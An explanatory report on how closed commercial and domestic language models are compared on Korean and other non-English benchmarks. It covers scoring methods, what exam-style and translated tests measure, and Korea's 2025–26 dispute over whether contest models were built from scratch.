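# Comparing closed commercial and domestic language models on non-English benchmarks

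## The models, the tests and how a score is made

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a text. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. The best-known models come from a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of these models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the owner's service. Many countries now have domestic models, which local developers have built or adapted for the national language. To compare closed and domestic models, people use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each model gets a score on the same questions.

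For example, a ministry, school or firm that wants a Korean-language assistant has to choose between a closed foreign model and a Korean one, and its main evidence is usually a table of benchmark scores. To interpret the table, readers need to know what kind of model each row describes, how it was tested and what the questions were. Korea has the fullest public record of these comparisons.

Scores are only part of why governments and firms pay for domestic models. Gordon (2026) reported in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Europe's chief concern is keeping personal data at home. In the Middle East and much of Asia it is building up a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Local fit is another reason. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI sells a Cantonese model, told Gordon that schools, hospitals and the police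 work in Cantonese while the big models concentrate on English and Mandarin. Chips, data centres and engineers are expensive, but Ting put the cost of training Votee's model at about $250,000 and argued that governments do not need the most powerful system.

### What kind of model, and where it runs

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict what comes next in a text and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to improve the prediction. The text is split into tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common English word is often a single token, while a Korean word may take several if the developer built the vocabulary mainly from English. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the best-known Korean exam test, reports that Polyglot-Ko, a family of Korean-only models, was trained on 167 to 219 billion tokens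 and Meta's Llama 2 on 2 trillion.

Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. After an exam question, it may write the answer or another exam question. To turn it into a chat model, the developer uses instruction tuning, which trains it further on requests paired with suitable replies, and often on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. This seems to change how a model responds much more than what it knows. Son and colleagues gave Korean exam questions to base and chat versions of the same models and mostly found small differences in scores. The chat version of the largest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored three and a half points lower than the base version.

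Many newer chat models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out long working before it answers. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model from LG, on questions from Korean professional licence exams. It got 60.0% right with the mode off and 67.7% with it on. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fell between the two at 62.2%. (Five of the paper's six authors work at LG's research lab.) The benefit of reasoning varied a lot by exam. It raised many models' scores in accountancy, which involves a lot of calculation, but did little in the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal papers, presumably because reasoning can't supply a law the model never learned.

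A closed model runs on its owner's machines. Users send it text through an API (application programming interface, a connection between programs), get text back and usually pay by the token. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. To test both kinds, Hong and colleagues ran the open-weight models on sixteen Nvidia A100 processors for four days and paid about $4,000 in API charges for the closed ones.

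Domestic models can be open-weight or closed. EXAONE 4.0 is open-weight, but HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean internet company Naver, was available only through an API when Son and colleagues tested it, as was GPT-4.

### One question, marked in two ways

Free-text answers are hard to grade automatically because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best automatic tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Some testers use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, while others pay people to grade. The most common way to avoid this problem is multiple choice, where the chosen letter is either right or wrong. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language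 Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that questions from popular tests can often be answered from the options alone.

Hong and colleagues print this question from the Korean exam for quality-management engineers:

> 전수검사가 불가능하여 반드시 샘플링검사를 하여야 하는 경우는?

In English: in which case is it impossible to inspect every item, so that one has to inspect a sample? The options are

- A) measuring the output voltage of electrical products
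- B) measuring the inner diameter of castings during machining
- C) testing whether light bulbs light up, on delivery
- D) estimating the average life of vacuum tubes, on delivery

The answer is D, since finding out how long a tube lasts means running it until it fails. (The paper's own translation has "import inspection" for what is here "on delivery". The Korean word, 수입검사, allows both readings, but in quality control it means the check on incoming goods.)

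Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, without having it write an answer. The testing program gives the model a prompt with the question, the four options and a last line that contains only "정답:" ("Answer:"). The model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, and the program looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Suppose they are 0.08 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.55 for D, with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other tokens. If D is correct, the model gets the point because D has the highest probability of the four. It would also get the point with 0.03 for D and less for each of the others, although it would then be very unlikely to write any of the four letters.

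*PalmX 2025* (2025), a contest on Arabic and Islamic culture, uses this method. Its organisers rescale the four values to add up to 1, which turns 0.55 into 0.69 but does not change which one is highest.

Other testers score the full text of each option in place of its letter. An option $y$ then has several tokens, $m$ of them, and the program adds up the logarithms of their probabilities, each one given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

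$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each extra token lowers the sum and long options tend to lose. In the vacuum-tube question, the right answer is the longest of the four. Biderman and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which are to divide the sum by the option's length in tokens or in bytes. The advantage of using bytes is that the length does not depend on how a model splits Korean into tokens.

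Under generative scoring, the model writes out its answer. Hong and colleagues used a Korean prompt that begins with an instruction to reason step by step and then give one of the letters A to D after "정답:". The question and options follow. As the model generated its reply token by token, the team always took the most probable next token for ordinary chat models but chose tokens partly at random for reasoning models, so a second run of a reasoning model can give a different reply. A good reply might go through the options, note that a life test uses up the tube, and end with "정답: D". The scoring program searches only for the word 정답, a colon and the first letter from A to E after that, and compares that letter with the key.

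This search finds no answer in a reply that reasons correctly but ends with "so the fourth option is right". Meta's Llama 4 models, for example, ended their replies with the English words "The best answer is" instead of the prescribed ending, and the smaller model's score on the licence questions halved when the prompt was in Korean. Part of a generative score therefore depends on following the format. Biderman and colleagues warn that outsiders can hardly separate that part from the rest unless the testers publish the replies and the extraction code.

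The method in Son and colleagues' main results falls in between. The prompt contains five solved questions and then the new one, and the model outputs the most probable token in its whole vocabulary, which may not be one of the four letters. This is probably why one of the smaller Qwen models scored 18.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four letters.

Likelihood scoring works on base models, even partly trained ones, and doesn't require extracting an answer letter from a written reply, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) notes. However, it prevents models from reasoning before they answer, which puts those that are strongest at reasoning at a disadvantage. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many APIs don't provide, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics, marked open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by their written answers.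 A table that combines the two sets of scores mixes two marking rules, and the choice of rule can change the order of the models.

The figure in the table is then the share of questions answered with the right letter, though testers still have to decide how to combine the results. Biderman and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, an English exam test with 57 subjects, change by several points depending on whether one averages over questions or over subjects. Hong and colleagues also counted how many of fourteen Korean licences each model would have earned. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, but passed only ten exams, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode passed twelve with 77.7%. Most of these exams require at least 40% in every subject as well as 60% overall, so a model that falls below 40% in one subject fails even if its average is high.

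### From GLUE-style suites to exam papers

Multiple-choice exams are a fairly recent way of testing models in languages other than English. Before that, researchers built their own versions of GLUE, a 2018 collection of English language-understanding tasks, and of its harder successor, SuperGLUE. These included CLUE in Chinese, FLUE in French, Russian SuperGLUE, *KLUE* in Korean (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2021), and later JGLUE in Japanese.

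KLUE has eight tasks. In the simplest, a model sorts news headlines into seven topics. In others, it rates from 0 to 5 how close two sentences are in meaning, decides whether one sentence follows from another, marks the names of people and places, or finds the words in an article that answer a question. The models of the time, BERT and its relatives, were small and could not do these tasks after pretraining alone. Researchers therefore fine-tuned the pretrained model separately for each task, training it on labelled examples (45,000 for the headlines) and testing it on others it had not seen. A KLUE score measured how well a model could do a task after this training. Park and colleagues found that Korean-specific models generally scored higher than multilingual ones.

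A year later, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) kept the format but made the tasks harder in *KOBEST*. In one item, the model reads "The war had begun" and must choose whether the likelier effect is that soldiers returned home or that soldiers went into battle. For another task, the team had writers compose yes/no questions about a paragraph. The paragraph alone had to contain the answer, so that general knowledge from pretraining would not help. Besides fine-tuning models, the team tested them with only a few examples or none.

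*Open Korean Corpora*, a survey by Cho, Moon and Song (2020; third edition June 2026), treats the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the turning point for Korean testing. A general chat model can attempt any task from a written request, so developers don't need to train a separate model for each one. Son and colleagues called the older linguistic tests obsolete and KLUE insufficient for large models, because it hardly tested reasoning. They modelled their own benchmark, KMMLU, on MMLU. Other Korean testers had translated MMLU, but the resulting translated benchmark still contained American law and slang. KMMLU is a native benchmark, with all 35,030 questions taken from Korean exams.

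The new tests reversed the rule that the KoBEST team had set for its writers. In KLUE and KoBEST, the input contained most of what a model needed, whereas an exam question provides little beyond the answer options. To answer a KMMLU question about how far the outer wall of an apartment block must stand from the road, a model must have learned the regulation in training or guess correctly. An exam score therefore mainly measures stored knowledge, some of it about Korean law and customs, together with the ability to read Korean and, in some subjects, to calculate. That is much of what matters in a model used as a legal assistant. KLUE's tasks, though old, are closer to the work of a firm that needs to sort complaints or extract names from contracts.

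The models also take only part of the exam. Hong and colleagues left out image-based questions and the later stages of the licence exams, in which human candidates write out their answers in full. Claude's twelve passes therefore cover only the multiple-choice papers.

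## What counts as a domestic model

Since domestic models can be closed or open-weight, and so can foreign ones, there are four combinations. For a test in Korean, they look like this:

| | Domestic | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | HyperCLOVA X through Naver's API | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models |
| **Open-weight** | LG's K-EXAONE, Upstage's Solar Open 2, SK Telecom's A.X K2 | Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma |

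One company can appear in two cells. When Naver announced its reasoning model HyperCLOVA X THINK in 2025, it planned to release the weights but had not yet done so, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils Reasoning Model 'HyperCLOVA X THINK' with Enhanced Language Capabilities*. Its lighter open model, HyperCLOVA X SEED, already had more than 500,000 downloads. A score labelled only "HyperCLOVA X" could therefore belong to an open or a closed model. A model's column also depends on the language of the test. Qwen, for example, is a domestic model when the questions are in Chinese.

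For a buyer, being able to run a model on its own servers can matter more than which country the model comes from. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers keeps its patients' data in the building, and Alibaba can't switch the model off. If it uses HyperCLOVA X through the API instead, it sends that data to Naver and depends on Naver to keep the service going.

The domestic column includes any model that a local developer built or adapted, and most Korean models are adaptations. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports a count of 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. Qwen alone accounted for 46.8%. The count doesn't measure use, because a small experiment and a flagship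 each count as one model, but it does mean that knowing that a model was made in Korea reveals little about where its abilities came from.

### Four degrees of domestic origin

A developer that trains from scratch starts with random weights and does all of the training itself. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens on a schedule of roughly 70 days with 512 Nvidia B200 processors. In the first stage, the company used 1.12 trillion tokens from its own crawl of the Korean web and 3.68 trillion tokens of English web text, mostly from a collection that Nvidia had published. A good score on Korean benchmarks for such a model shows that the developer can choose data and complete a very large training run, and that the model's knowledge of Korea comes from that run.

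Even so, not everything in it is Korean. SK Telecom based the model's attention mechanism, the part that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, largely on designs by the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom also used "stronger open-source models" to write some of the training text. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes how Naver fine-tuned a small Qwen model to filter Korean documents by quality score.

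Continued pretraining, in which developers train a foreign base model further on local text, is a common route to a national model outside Korea too. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) compares about 80 models and groups those adapted from a global base separately. The group includes Llama-Krikri and Meltemi for Greek, Bielik for Polish, PersianMind for Persian and AceGPT-v2 for Arabic. If Llama-Krikri does well on a Greek exam, Meta deserves part of the credit, but the score alone doesn't show how much. The Greek developers' contribution is the difference between that score and the original Llama's score on the same questions, marked in the same way.

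In light fine-tuning, the developer trains a foreign model on a comparatively small set of requests and replies. A good exam score then proves very little about the local developer. Base and chat versions scored similarly in Son and colleagues' tests, so a fine-tuned Qwen that does well on KMMLU could probably answer most of the questions before it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can improve the style of the Korean, and can raise a generative score just by training the model to end its reply in the required form.

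A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a foreign closed model, which researchers call distillation. The developer sends the closed model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar replies. Developers can combine distillation with any of the other three methods, so a model trained from scratch may also have learned from GPT or Claude. A good score on a local benchmark then partly reflects the closed model's ability. If the new model ties with the closed model on a Korean test, the tie is weaker evidence of independent ability than a tie between unrelated models.

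Documented cases of distillation are harder to find, because developers rarely describe this part of their data in detail. Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B, from December 2023, comes close. The European Open Source AI Index lists its base as Mistral-7B, a French model, and notes that the documentation mentions only an "Orca-style" and an "Alpaca-style" dataset for fine-tuning. OpenAI models generated the replies in the original Orca and Alpaca data, but "style" doesn't specify how the replies in Upstage's datasets were produced. Two years later, Upstage entered a state contest with a model it said it had trained from scratch.

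### Korea's contest and its originality rule

In that contest, the Ministry of Science and ICT gives teams processors and data to build a national foundation model, a large general model that others can build on. Five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, presented their first models on 30 December 2025. The call for proposals required domestic development "from design to pre-training", with no licensing problems over other companies' models. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry's guidance also ruled out fine-tuned foreign models. But in early January a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*). Two disputes over the phrase's meaning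 had already begun by then.

#### Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of having derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* describes it, was a similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' layer-norm weights. These are short lists of numbers, one or two per layer, that rescale the signals inside the network. Ko had compared them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

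$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Layer-norm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so their cosine similarity can be high even when their patterns differ. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987 because both consist of numbers near 1, even though one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first fixes this. The centred lists are (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and their cosine, known as the Pearson correlation, is −1.

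Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with this correction and two controls: INTELLECT-3, which is known to be a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no connection with either model.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |

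The analysis found that Solar Open was closer to an unrelated Microsoft model than to GLM by the original measure. It also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case someone had shifted the layers, and found no match. The analysis is unlikely to favour Upstage because it comes from the accuser's own company.

Upstage had meanwhile invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing on 2 January and showed them its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, also compared the two models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries and GLM's about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, the figure Kim gave, and about 53% of GLM's. Kim said that related tokenizers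 usually share more than 70%. Ko apologised within two days of the briefing.

#### Naver and the Qwen encoder

The charge against Naver was different, and Naver admitted using Chinese technology. Its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think reads images with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. Seungwon Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between this encoder and one from Alibaba's Qwen. The Pearson correlation was also high, so the correction that cleared Upstage does not remove the similarity here.

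Naver replied that the language model was the brain and the encoder only an "optic nerve" that Naver could replace with its own technology. Critics answered that an encoder also selects what matters in an image, which is part of the brain's work. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters. That looks too high, since 12% of the model's 32 billion parameters is nearly 4 billion, and the vision encoder Naver later built has 637 million.

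The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. The first round had awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by ten outside experts, and 25 for user evaluations. The experts read technical reports and training logs. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI because its score was too low. Naver Cloud was among the top four on points, according to Venture Square, but the ministry eliminated it for lack of originality.

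Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung gave two versions of the rule at the briefing. According to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said that external encoders were common in development and that the problem was Naver's use of the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. Under this version, a team could keep a foreign encoder by training it further. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Ryu also said a team using open source had to show that it had retrained the component after "completely clearing the weights", which means that further training is not enough.

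The difference matters because "frozen" fits only part of what Naver did. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, Naver writes that it built the vision encoder on the architecture of Qwen2.5-VL (press reports call the model Qwen 2.4) and kept training it throughout. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), on the smaller model Naver presented at the same time, describes an audio encoder that stayed frozen. Naver took that encoder from another Qwen model, whose developers had started from OpenAI's Whisper. The 99.51% figure is consistent with continued training of the vision encoder, because an untouched copy would match exactly, apart from rounding. It also leaves little doubt that the encoder started from Qwen's weights. Naver therefore failed the stricter version of the rule, but it could argue that the larger model met the looser one.

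The ruling is of limited help in interpreting Korean exam scores because it gives the whole model a single label, while the vision encoder matters only for tests with images. KMMLU has no images, so the encoder isn't used. Naver trained the language model on text first, with 6 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, and added images afterwards. The model's KMMLU score is therefore mainly evidence about Naver's own training, while its score on a Korean test with charts and photographs partly reflects Alibaba's.

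The other teams passed, although experts criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for how they had credited other people's work. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail them. It also promised to replace the single threshold with graded scores for how much of the training a team had done itself. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, would drop the from-scratch rule. He told Digital Today that the test should be whether the country has the right and the ability to modify and run the model independently. An open-weight foreign model under a permissive licence could meet that test, but using one would do less to build Korean developers' skills, which the ministry also wanted from the contest.

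Naver accepted the decision and did not apply again. *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026) presents Naver's own audio encoder and a vision encoder trained from random weights. Naver's new 4-billion-parameter model uses both and beat the 8-billion-parameter one on every benchmark in the comparison. The gains were largest in mathematics and reasoning, where Naver credits additional reasoning training, so they don't show how good the new encoder is by itself.

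### What each test of provenance can miss

Comparing weights works well when a developer has fine-tuned another model and published the result, because fine-tuning changes the weights little. In INTELLECT-3, Sionic AI found that more than 90% of the layer-norm values in the first three layers had changed, but the average change in the first layer was only about 0.0005. From the fourteenth layer on, fewer than 10% of the values had changed.

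The method needs the weights of both models, though, so it can't be used on a model that is available only through an API, and someone has to guess which foreign model to compare. A developer could also hide a copy by reordering the units inside the network and their connections. The model would give the same answers, but a comparison of the weights position by position would find almost no correlation. Sionic's result for Solar Open therefore removes the evidence of copying but does not prove that none took place. The layer norms it compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and Sionic concludes that they cannot establish whether Solar Open was copied. It recommends two published methods: HuRef, which uses the directions of the weight vectors, and REEF, which compares the models' internal responses.

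Tokenizer overlap is easy to measure but is weaker evidence of a model's origin. Naver made the tokenizer for its 32B model by taking an open one from OpenAI and replacing the rules for Korean with rules learned from its own text. The average token length in general Korean text rose from 1.56 characters to 2.15. Anyone comparing vocabularies would find the link to OpenAI, but a vocabulary contains no knowledge of Korean law or history, and Naver itself trained the language model. Comparing vocabularies can also miss borrowed weights, since a developer can fit a new tokenizer to them and retrain the layers that connect the two.

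Training logs are the most direct evidence of a start from scratch. They record the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with random weights gives all tokens about the same probability. For Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, the loss should therefore begin near $\ln 196{,}608 \approx 12.2$ and fall slowly over the whole run. A run that starts from a trained model and keeps its tokenizer begins much lower. If the developer has replaced the tokenizer, the loss may also begin high, but it should then drop unusually fast, so reviewers need the whole curve. They also need checkpoints, the weights saved at many points in the run, because the developer supplies the logs and could edit them, while checkpoints are much harder to fake.

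None of these tests would detect training on a closed model's outputs. The weights start out random, the tokenizer can be new and the loss curve looks normal, because the outputs are in the training text. Reviewers would have to examine the training data to find them, and developers seldom publish that data in full.

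## What a language benchmark measures

A vendor that advertises a model's "Korean language understanding" may mean any of four abilities: command of the language, knowledge of local facts, general knowledge expressed in Korean, or reasoning in Korean. A model can be strong in one and weak in another, and benchmarks differ widely in how much weight they give each.

### Four abilities under one name

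Command of the language covers grammar, word structure, pronunciation and the forms that show respect. *KoBALT* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests it with 700 questions written by linguists, each with ten options. One question gives the example of 값 ("price"), which Koreans write with two final consonants but pronounce *gap*, with only the first. The model has to find the one word among the ten options that doesn't drop a consonant in this way. The answer is 깎다 ("to trim"), because its ㄲ looks like a pair of consonants but counts as one.

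The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 61% of all the questions right but only 31% of those on phonetics and phonology. This is probably partly because models learn mostly from text, and Korean spelling hides sound changes like the one in 값. People don't show the same weakness. On *KoGEM*, the 1,524-question grammar test introduced in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025), people scored 66.7% in phonology and 70.8% in semantics, while the reasoning model s1-32B scored 39.9% and 62.6%.

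Those people averaged only 63.0% over the whole test, so it must measure something besides the ability to speak Korean. Much of it tests grammar as schools teach it. One KoBALT question likewise requires identifying the sentence that contains an embedded clause with a one-place predicate, which plenty of fluent speakers couldn't do. Seoul National University's web page for the benchmark, *KoBALT-700*, lists 104 questions on agreement, which includes the verb forms that honour the subject of a sentence, but only three on how speakers mark their social relationship through speech style and forms of address. A firm therefore learns little from a KoBALT total about whether a chatbot will address elderly customers properly.

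*CLIcK* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests knowledge of local facts. Its questions come from six Korean exams and from GPT-4, which wrote some based on a textbook for immigrants. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) translates one of the questions: which number should one call for an emergency patient, 112, 119, 118 or 911? The Korean answer is 119. A model could interpret the question correctly and still answer 911 because it was trained mostly on American text.

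The usual test of general knowledge is a translated version of MMLU. One of MMLU's anatomy questions is about which body cavity contains the pituitary gland. The answer, the cranial cavity, is the same in South Korea and the United States, so a model that can answer the question in English only has to recognise it in Korean.

Reasoning tests give the model most of the facts and leave it to work out the rest. Ko-GSM8K is a Korean version of GSM8K, an English set of school maths problems. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the others for $2 each. The model has to compute (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. Seoul National University's Ko-MuSR instead uses stories of 200 to 600 words, including murder mysteries.

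In practice the four abilities overlap. About a third of CLIcK (650 of 1,995 questions) tests language and the rest tests culture, so its total score combines two of them. Vocabulary can belong to both. *Knowing the Words, Missing the Meaning* (2025) found that models had trouble with Korean words and idioms of Chinese origin when the Korean meaning differs from the standard Chinese one. For example, 공부 means "study" in Korean, but its characters (工夫) mean time, effort or skill in Chinese. A model adapted from a Chinese base might be especially prone to such mistakes, although the study did not isolate that effect.

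Translated questions can test general knowledge and reasoning reasonably well, but not other abilities. A question about how Koreans pronounce 값, for example, has no English original to translate. Translated benchmarks therefore mainly test the two abilities that a strong foreign model can carry over from English, and they leave out most of what a domestic developer might do better.

### What translation changes

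The simplest problem with a translated benchmark is awkward or wrong wording. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) machine-translated MMLU into 41 languages and asked native speakers to correct samples in some of them. The reviewers edited 36.9% of what they reviewed. For Korean and nine other languages, the team used MMMLU, a translation OpenAI commissioned from professionals, so the Korean version should have fewer such errors.

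Even a good translation can change how hard a question is. Suppose an English test asks which patients a paediatrician treats. The Korean term, 소아과 의사, contains the word for a small child (소아), which gives the answer away. A question that depends on an English idiom becomes harder, because the translator has to explain the idiom or lose its meaning.

Professional translators can fix the wording but not the assumptions behind the questions. Singh and colleagues had annotators label 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. A question counted as *culturally sensitive* if at least half of its annotators said it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect, and as *culturally agnostic* otherwise. Overall, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, but the share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that depended on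 a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Nearly three quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States. The Moral Scenarios questions include an instruction to judge by "moral standards in the US", and a faithful Korean translation keeps that instruction.

To see whether this affects rankings, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample and on each subset. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones. Part of this difference comes from the subsets' sizes and subject mix. The agnostic subset makes up 72% of the whole sample, so its ranking can hardly differ much from the overall one. The sensitive subset is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and 56% of it comes from the humanities, compared with 23% of the whole sample. A model that is good at humanities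 would rank higher on it even if culture made no difference. The labels are most useful for removing American questions from a translated test, which makes it a fairer test of general knowledge but still doesn't measure knowledge of Korea.

Other benchmarks adapt the questions or avoid translation. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias that Kim, Suk and colleagues describe, sorts the items of an English test into those that could be translated directly, those that had to be rewritten for Korea and those that had to be dropped. INCLUDE, a 2024 benchmark, collects questions from local exams in 44 languages. Its questions fit their countries, but the Greek and Korean exams are different tests, so a model's scores in the two languages aren't directly comparable.

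How much a local exam adds depends on the subject. Hong and colleagues compared four models' scores on the medicine, accounting and law questions in the Korean MMMLU with the same models' scores on KMMLU-Pro, their test made from Korean professional licence exams. In medicine the two scores were close. The gap was widest in law, as expected if the MMMLU questions test US law even when written in Korean. The two sets of law questions may also differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

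On the pharmacist exam in KMMLU-Pro, OpenAI's o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 85%, but none would have qualified for a licence because each fell below the minimum score in the law subject. A translated medical test would have shown their strength in pharmacy but not this weakness in law.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Even a native exam may not test whether a model can apply what it knows. A legal assistant, for example, has to know the rule on custody and then decide whether that rule fits the client's case. *KLEAR*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues at Yonsei University and the data company Datumo, examines how often Korean benchmarks require the second step. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort 7,340 questions from CLIcK, KMMLU-Pro and KMMLU-Redux (a cleaned selection from KMMLU) into four levels. The last column shows the average accuracy of three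 Korean models, K-EXAONE, Solar Open and A.X K1, the predecessor of SK Telecom's A.X K2.

| What the model has to do | Example from CLIcK | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | How many justices sit on the Constitutional Court? (Nine) | 61.1% | 74.5% |
| Apply a rule whose condition the question states | Divorcing parents can't agree on custody. Who decides? (The family court) | 10.4% | 88.5% |
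| Judge whether a case meets a rule's condition | How can someone with large deposits protect all of them? (Divide them among several institutions) | 12.0% | 75.1% |
| Choose between competing rules | Which of several royal policies fits a text on the power of the chief minister? | 16.4% | 60.0% |

The 61.1% is an estimate, because assigning a question to a level is partly a matter of judgement. On a sample of 60 questions, GPT-5.4 gave the same level as a human annotator 69% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 57% of the time. Still, recall accounts for the largest share of questions in all three benchmarks, from 50.6% of KMMLU-Pro to 73.6% of KMMLU-Redux. The Korean models did better on questions that stated the condition of the rule than on recall questions.

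Accuracy falls from the second level to the fourth, but that doesn't prove that the models have trouble applying rules, because most fourth-level questions come from professional licence exams, which also require more specialised knowledge. To keep the required knowledge fixed, the team had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules involved in each starting question and then write harder questions using only that list. In a trial, 1.9% of the drafts written with the list required outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% of those written without it. GPT-5.5 also checked the drafts, and the team rejected any that the much weaker GPT-5-nano answered correctly. After human checks, 287 of 1,964 drafts remained.

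In one of the starting questions, an investigator hangs charcoal in the air space of a container of fire debris to collect traces of fuel, and the model has to name the method, which is adsorption. The first new version replaces "charcoal" with "small black carbonaceous granules", so the model has to recognise it. The second version adds details that suggest other methods: a hot water bath and droplets (steam distillation), a vial of solvent (solvent extraction), and the air space itself (the headspace method). The answer is still adsorption, since the carbon captures the fuel. A.X K1 described the methods correctly but chose headspace. When the researchers gave it the definitions, it switched to solvent extraction. It reached the right answer only after they also explained that the method depends on how the fuel is captured, not where.

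To see whether this was typical, the team used 30 sets of questions, each containing the original and at least one new question at each of the two harder levels. GPT-5.4 classified every wrong answer from the three Korean models as mainly a failure of knowledge, application or something else. Failures of application made up 37.3% of wrong answers to the original questions, 60.0% at the next level and 76.9% at the hardest. Some of the rise reflects cleaner questions, since the "something else" category, which includes defective questions, shrank from about 21% to 9% of wrong answers. Without that category, the share of application failures still rises from 47% to 84%.

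The team then gave eight models the 287 new questions three times: alone, with three relevant facts, and with those facts plus an explanation of how they apply.

| Model | Type | Question only | With facts | With facts and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | Korean, open-weight | 46.7% | 80.1% | 89.9% |
| A.X K1 | Korean, open-weight | 42.5% | 70.0% | 82.9% |
| Solar Open | Korean, open-weight | 31.7% | 68.3% | 80.5% |
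| Aya Expanse 32B | Multilingual, open-weight | 24.0% | 39.7% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Chinese, open-weight | 61.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | Chinese, open-weight | 71.1% | 84.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 84.7% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 92.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

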